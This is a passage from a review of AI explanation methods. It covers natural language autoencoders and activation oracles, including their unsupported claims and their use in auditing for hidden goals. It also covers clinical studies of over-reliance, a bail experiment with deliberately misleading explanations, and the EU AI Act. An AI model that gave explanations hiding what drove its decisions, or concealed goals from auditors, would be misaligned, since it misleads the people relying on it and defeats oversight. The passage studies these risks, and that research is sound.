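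The verbalizer in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, probably invented details that the activation didn't contain, rather than hiding real ones in code. Dingeto replaced specific claims in the descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a clear difference, although reconstruction from the full descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test isn't very sensitive. When the activation did encode a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 8%, which is still low. Linear probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic.

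### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a philosophical objection that doesn't depend on codes, which is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the second explains what the activation does. Replacing that explanation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can identify a suspect without knowing what the suspect did.

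Identifying an activation and explaining it are less distinct than this example suggests. The word "sorry" might produce one activation when a model softens bad news and another when it writes an apology for a character in a story, so a description that explained the difference would help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld accept that explanatory words can affect the reconstruction, although their conclusion says that the score is "completely insensitive" to them. A weaker form of their argument still holds, because training rewards the verbalizer for telling the two activations apart, and it could do this just as well with the two explanations swapped.

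Anthropic's steering results are the best evidence that descriptions don't use words as a code. In the most convincing one, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description led Claude to choose odd numbers more often. This would be surprising if "reward" stood for something unrelated, so the words had probably kept their ordinary meaning.

But the result doesn't show that the original description was true. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the steering may work like telling Claude in a prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. To check this, one could add the same sentence about rewards to the description of an unrelated activation, make the same edit and steer with that difference. If Claude responded just as strongly, the original experiment would be no evidence about what Claude's activation had encoded. Even a successful experiment would leave open whether the activation was a belief about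 rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. This evidence also comes from Claude's behaviour, not from the FVE.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works least well where people most need it. Researchers could search the training data to explain why Claude answered in Russian, but there may be no similar record of a hidden goal. Šekrst and Geld propose that developers report the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and mark the explanatory part as a hypothesis until an experiment on the model has tested it. This would show readers which claims the FVE doesn't test, though it wouldn't make the descriptions more accurate.

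### Picking the true account from a line-up

A more direct test is whether a description helps a reader tell true statements from false ones. Denamganaï tested this with Anthropic's released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of details such as the topic or the user's request, then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. Another language model read the NLA's description of one activation and tried to pick the true account.

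The false versions sometimes give themselves away, so Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from a different conversation. The result is a gain over this baseline:

gain = (score with the right description − score with a wrong one) / (1 − score with a wrong one)

If the score is 0.56 with the wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, the gain is 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12%. Qwen had that gain, and Gemma's was about 25%. The same language model gained 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. Denamganaï expected this difference because NLA training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false account.

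Codes shared between a verbalizer and its reconstructor don't seem to be the main reason for the poor results. For Qwen, the other NLA's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor. Gemma's own reconstructor had some advantage, so it may share a partial code with Gemma's verbalizer. Replacing Gemma's NLA with an activation oracle didn't solve the problem either, with a gain of 19%. But the oracle received only the general request "Describe this text.", and specific questions might have worked better.

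Denamganaï also tested the NLA descriptions on something people can't learn by reading the conversation, namely whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A second run without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint and helped little in working out whether it had mattered. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that activations may contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's probe shows that the activations of these two models contained at least some of it, which was missing from the verbalizers' descriptions.

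### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the reconstructor's task. It has to produce a single activation, so the best it can do is aim for the average of all the activations that fit the description. If every activation has length 1, the smallest possible average error is:

error = 2 − 2 × (length of the average activation that fits the description)

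Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to (0, 0), so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and asks it to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves close to (1, 0) and the error almost disappears. The verbalizer's reward combines the results at many noise levels:

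reward = −½ ∫ ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε is the noise the program added, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ measures how much of the activation is still visible through the noise. The program averages the squared error over random noise at each level.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, ordinary NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
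|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The classification columns show how often another language model could answer questions about the text from the description alone. Flow-NLA kept this accuracy about the same while making fewer unsupported claims and writing errors, though most of its claims still lacked support. It mainly prevented the decline that ordinary training causes, and its rate of unsupported claims stayed close to or below the rate after the warm start.

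It is also unclear why Flow-NLA helped. The argument about averages explains why Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information, but not why it should discourage false claims, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward such claims. They also note other differences between the runs, so the new reward may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Training the target model to be readable

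Dingeto changes the target model instead. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training. Each one tries to read chosen content, such as whether a certain word appeared recently, from the model's activations:

loss = error in predicting the next token + *w* × error of the added predictors

The number *w* sets how much the second term counts. Training changes the model so that the chosen content is easy to read. Dingeto then checks this with new probes that were not used in training.

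On the template stories, the new probes recovered the chosen content perfectly. New verbalizers described it correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With RECAP, 44–46% of the words that a verbalizer reported had appeared in the text, compared with 6% without it. Making 64 words readable did not clearly reduce prediction accuracy, but making 512 words readable did.

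The probes were more reliable than the verbalizer. With RECAP, a probe separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with a score of 0.965, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with whichever false word worsens the reconstruction least. This removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty for using a false word. The probe still scored 0.952 at detecting the false words with RECAP, but only 0.508 without it.

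Like other joint training, RECAP produces a different model, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain a frozen one. Developers also have to choose the content in advance. RECAP gave no advantage for words they hadn't chosen, so it wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody thought to look for. A model may also store information without using it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

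### Confidence in an oracle's answers

Another kind of score estimates how likely a particular answer is to be right. Researchers can test it on questions with known answers. It is well calibrated if, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure confidence on four oracles, with 6,000 Taboo questions for each combination. The secret word was one of 20, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table gives the range across the oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the last column shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

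| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle scores all 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
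| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one example, the stated confidence was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. When the researchers sampled 20 answers instead, 75% matched the right answer and 10% matched the wrong one.

Scoring a list of candidates worked best. In free text, oracles often answered with a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the real secret. A list excludes these generic words, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have a list. If the right answer is missing from the list, the oracle will still pick one of the wrong ones.

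For free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend scoring each answer by how often repeated samples agree. They needed only five secret words with known answers to adjust the sampling so that agreement roughly matched accuracy. The probability of the answer word ranked answers about as well and took only one run. Even without known answers, either score can help auditors decide which answers to investigate first.

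These results apply to one-word secrets, and agreement would be much harder to count among paragraphs about a model's motives. Counting agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that the oracle makes consistently. An oracle that can't recognize "leaf" could give the same wrong answer 20 times.

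## What explanations do to people who rely on them

A doctor usually has no probe, edited X-ray or second explainer to check an explanation with. The important test in a clinic is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. The main danger is over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Both true and false explanations can lead to over-reliance.

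### Sentences and heat maps for chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading them but were not specialist radiologists. Each X-ray came with a finding, such as pneumonia, suggested by an AI system. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

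Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. This is different from faithfulness to the classifier. It is also separate from whether the suggestion was right, so there are four combinations:

| | Suggestion is wrong | Suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation is mostly incorrect** | It can reveal the error | It can cause needless doubt |
| **Explanation is mostly correct** | It can mislead | It can convince |

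Averaged over all cases, the four kinds of support made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the text accompanying a wrong suggestion was relatively correct, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had no explanation. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, because text again made them more inclined to agree.

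Heat maps and text together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the suggestion, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the quality did not match, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A doctor can't use this result to decide when to trust an explanation, because checking for a match requires knowing whether the suggestion is right.

Participants liked text best and heat maps least. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an explainer is safe. The study is limited because it took place online in a single session and made many comparisons, several of which only just reached statistical significance.

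### Where the sentences come from

The text generator in this study was trained on MIMIC-NLE, a dataset of explanations taken from radiology reports. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*. They searched 227,827 reports for sentences that explain a finding, which often contain phrases such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for". A program identified the findings in each sentence, and 12 rules determined which findings were evidence for others. For example, if a sentence mentions consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) and pneumonia, the consolidation counts as evidence for the pneumonia.

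This produced 38,003 explanations. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and found that 92 used the extracted evidence correctly to explain the diagnosis. Rio-Torto and colleagues note that about 15% have no evidence label, either because the sentence contains no evidence or because the program doesn't recognise the kind it contains.

Kayser, Emde and colleagues trained three text generators on the dataset, each jointly with a classifier. A clinician rated the generators' sentences between 2.60 and 2.90 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for the radiologists' own. The lowest-rated generator scored highest on an automatic measure of whether a sentence mentions the right evidence. It often just mentioned "lung opacity", by far the most common kind of evidence in the dataset.

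The training data may partly explain why the sentences encouraged over-reliance. MIMIC-NLE contains explanations only for findings that a radiologist considered present or possible, and the generator receives the correct diagnosis during training. It therefore learns to write sentences that support whatever diagnosis it is given, and sees no examples that express doubt about a wrong one. If the classifier mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia, the generator will probably justify that diagnosis as fluently as it would a correct one.

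### Heat maps as a warning about biased advice

A faithful explanation should help people notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study in the medical journal JAMA. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

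Everyone judged two cases without AI and six with it. Half of the AI predictions came from a standard model and half from a systematically biased one. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. For the biased model, these highlighted things that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 73.0% without AI:

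| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, and called the result surprising. Rudin's view that an explanation would have exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut may be true for developers searching for faults, but busy clinicians can miss such a warning even when they look at it.

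*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop in accuracy to argue for verifying AI systems rather than explaining them. The study supports the claim that explanations are a weak safeguard, but it gives no reason to think that the heat maps caused the drop, because accuracy fell at least as far without them. The participants were also younger than average, answered a web survey and were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better.

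### How an explanation can raise reliance without improving judgement

Wrong advice by itself makes people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

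An explanation can make this worse if it makes all advice more convincing. Oddly, it can do so while raising average accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no decisions, where the AI is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30:

| Support | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 80% | 40% | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 90% | 50% | 63 + 15 = 78 |
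| Explanation that helps people spot errors | 90% | 30% | 63 + 21 = 84 |

In the second row, the explanation gives the user no help in telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy rises only because most of the advice is right. If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, the effect is:

change in accuracy = rise in acceptance × (2 × share of advice that is right − 1)

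If 70% of the advice is right, an explanation that raises acceptance by 10 percentage points raises accuracy by 4 points. If only 30% is right, which could happen if a hospital uses the model on patients unlike those it learned from, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 4 points. A trial that reports only average accuracy can't distinguish such an explanation from a useful one.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results for right and wrong advice separately. Adding written explanations to advice from a multimodal AI system raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice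 did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. These results look more like the second row of the table than the third.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues suggest that people trust text because it sounds assertive and human. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar concern about generative models plausible but finds no direct test of it in the studies it reviewed. The comparison of text with heat maps comes close to a direct test, but a sentence also contains more specific information than a heat map, so tone may not be the only reason people trust text.

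The effect also depends on what users know. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations of skin diagnoses, including some written by language models, made lay people more prone to follow the AI uncritically. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that in a study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. These findings are compatible, because people who can't judge a case well themselves can gain the most from a good explanation but are also least able to tell when one is bad.

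### When explanations help

Explanations can substantially improve people's performance if they can be checked quickly. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on visual inspection. In one, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had up to 35 minutes to look for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. In the other, radiologists searched 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score for each picture, and some also saw a heat map of the suspicious regions.

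The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists. Both studies were large (9,600 and 5,650 judgements), and the participants did realistic versions of their own jobs. If a heat map highlights a spot where a component might be missing, a worker can check within seconds. The map works as a search aid, so it doesn't matter much whether it is faithful to the AI's reasons. A written claim that a haze in the lung suggests pneumonia is harder to check, because judging it takes much the same skill as making the diagnosis.

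Part of the factory gain could still come from workers relying on the AI more overall. The AI alone reached 95.6% accuracy, averaged over faulty and faultless boards, so workers who followed it more often would usually have done better even if the maps didn't help them spot its mistakes.

Other trials found smaller or less certain benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a trial with 76 dermatologists, average accuracy was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

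The format of a visual explanation matters too. In a study by Prinster and colleagues, which *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also describes, physicians saw either a box around the relevant part of an X-ray or a typical example of the suggested disease to compare it with. When the advice was right, they were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Neither format protected them from bad advice, and they seemed largely unaware that the format had influenced them. This is a mild warning about Rudin's prototype networks, which also explain by comparison, though radiologists, not a network, made the explanations in this study.

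Some of the best recent evidence for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answer as a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a brief diagnosis.

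Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they came with step-by-step reasoning, 63–80% when they headed a list, and 25–31% when they came as a brief answer. The reasoning therefore seems to have made right answers more persuasive without making wrong ones easier to reject.

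GPT-4 also gave the right diagnosis more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for brief answers), so the radiologists who saw this reasoning had better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. That check weakens the main result but doesn't refute it, because it excluded many of the cases where AI could have made a difference. GPT-4 is also much less capable than current models. With a more accurate model, following the advice more often would help more, and users would have less practice at noticing errors.

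Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The results look encouraging until the question turns to safety:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
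| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Six studies are too few to settle the matter, and some were tiny. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases where its answer was deliberately wrong. Both studies with positive results tried something other than a standard explanation. One added deliberate friction to the process, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Both methods fit the general approach described in *Show me the evidence*, which is to prompt users to weigh the evidence themselves.

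Better-designed studies in the review also tended to find smaller benefits. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant improvement. The surgeons changed some decisions after seeing an explanation, 31% of them for the worse. When 45 emergency physicians used an AI system with heat maps in their normal work, their diagnoses did not change.

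Most of the heat maps in these studies came from Grad-CAM and similar formulas, not from trained explainers. A more faithful explainer could give users better information, but they would still see the same kind of picture, so there is little reason to expect them to get better at noticing wrong advice.

### Driving and bail decisions

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats autonomous driving, like healthcare, as a safety-critical use of explanations. Passengers can check some explanations more easily than doctors can, by looking out of the window. If a car displays "stopping because the light is red", they can see whether the light is red but not whether it caused the stop. A text generator like the one by Kim and colleagues could get the cause wrong.

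If the medical findings carry over, a run of sentences that match the road would make passengers trust the car more, including in situations it can't handle. An obviously false sentence might reduce their trust and cause someone to take over from a car that was driving safely. These are predictions rather than measured effects. An important difference from medicine is that a passenger may have only a second or two to question a manoeuvre, while a doctor may have minutes to question a diagnosis.

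Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, give direct evidence from law that an explanation can win trust by leaving out what matters. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and failures to appear in court, and most objected to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

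They also generated three explanations of this model, each a short list of rules that reproduced nearly all of its predictions. In the second phase, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
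| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The misleading explanations could agree with the model so closely because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. Rudin raised the same problem about explanations of COMPAS. A trained explainer can mislead in this way without anyone intending it, as FastSHAP's surrogate does when it gives a dark background some of the credit that belongs to the metal marker.

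Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The students trusted the model even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Six other students could query the model interactively, for instance about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. That group is far too small to prove that interaction works, but the result makes sense, because a user who can choose the questions is harder to mislead by omission.

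### What EU law asks for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it (deployers) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output.

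Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and some policing and court work. A system that assesses defendants for bail would probably qualify. Patients generally can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of a chest X-ray classifier's diagnosis, because the classifier usually counts as high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III.

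The dates changed in 2026. Under the original timetable, both articles were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's lawmakers then adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, on 8 July 2026, with entry into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the earlier proposal, gives these final deadlines for Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 13:

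| High-risk systems | Latest start date in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Negotiators can alter dates before adoption, so organisations should confirm them in the published regulation. Article 86 is outside Chapter III, so a delay limited to that chapter would leave the article's start date at 2 August 2026. The right's practical effect during the delay is less clear, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* adds that the proposal also affected when deployers must start informing people about the use of such systems. People could therefore have a right to an explanation without knowing that AI was used in the decision.

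Articles 13 and 14 do not prescribe a technique, so a post hoc explainer could help an organisation comply with both, but it is unlikely to be enough by itself. Article 13 is about appropriate use, and Article 14 requires providers to design for oversight by people who know about the tendency to over-rely on AI. A text generator that leads doctors to accept more wrong diagnoses works against both aims, even if its explanations are clear. A provider could make a much stronger case with a trial on the intended users that reports results separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

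Article 86 is harder to satisfy with an explainer, because it concerns the whole decision, including what the official or employee did with the AI's output. A heat map or list of scores describes at most the model's part. The explanation also has to be true. The bail explanation that left out race and gender would strike most readers as clear and meaningful, but it would misstate the main elements of the decision. A deployer may find it easier to defend a narrower statement that someone has tested on the actual model, such as a statement that removing one entry from the file would have changed the result.
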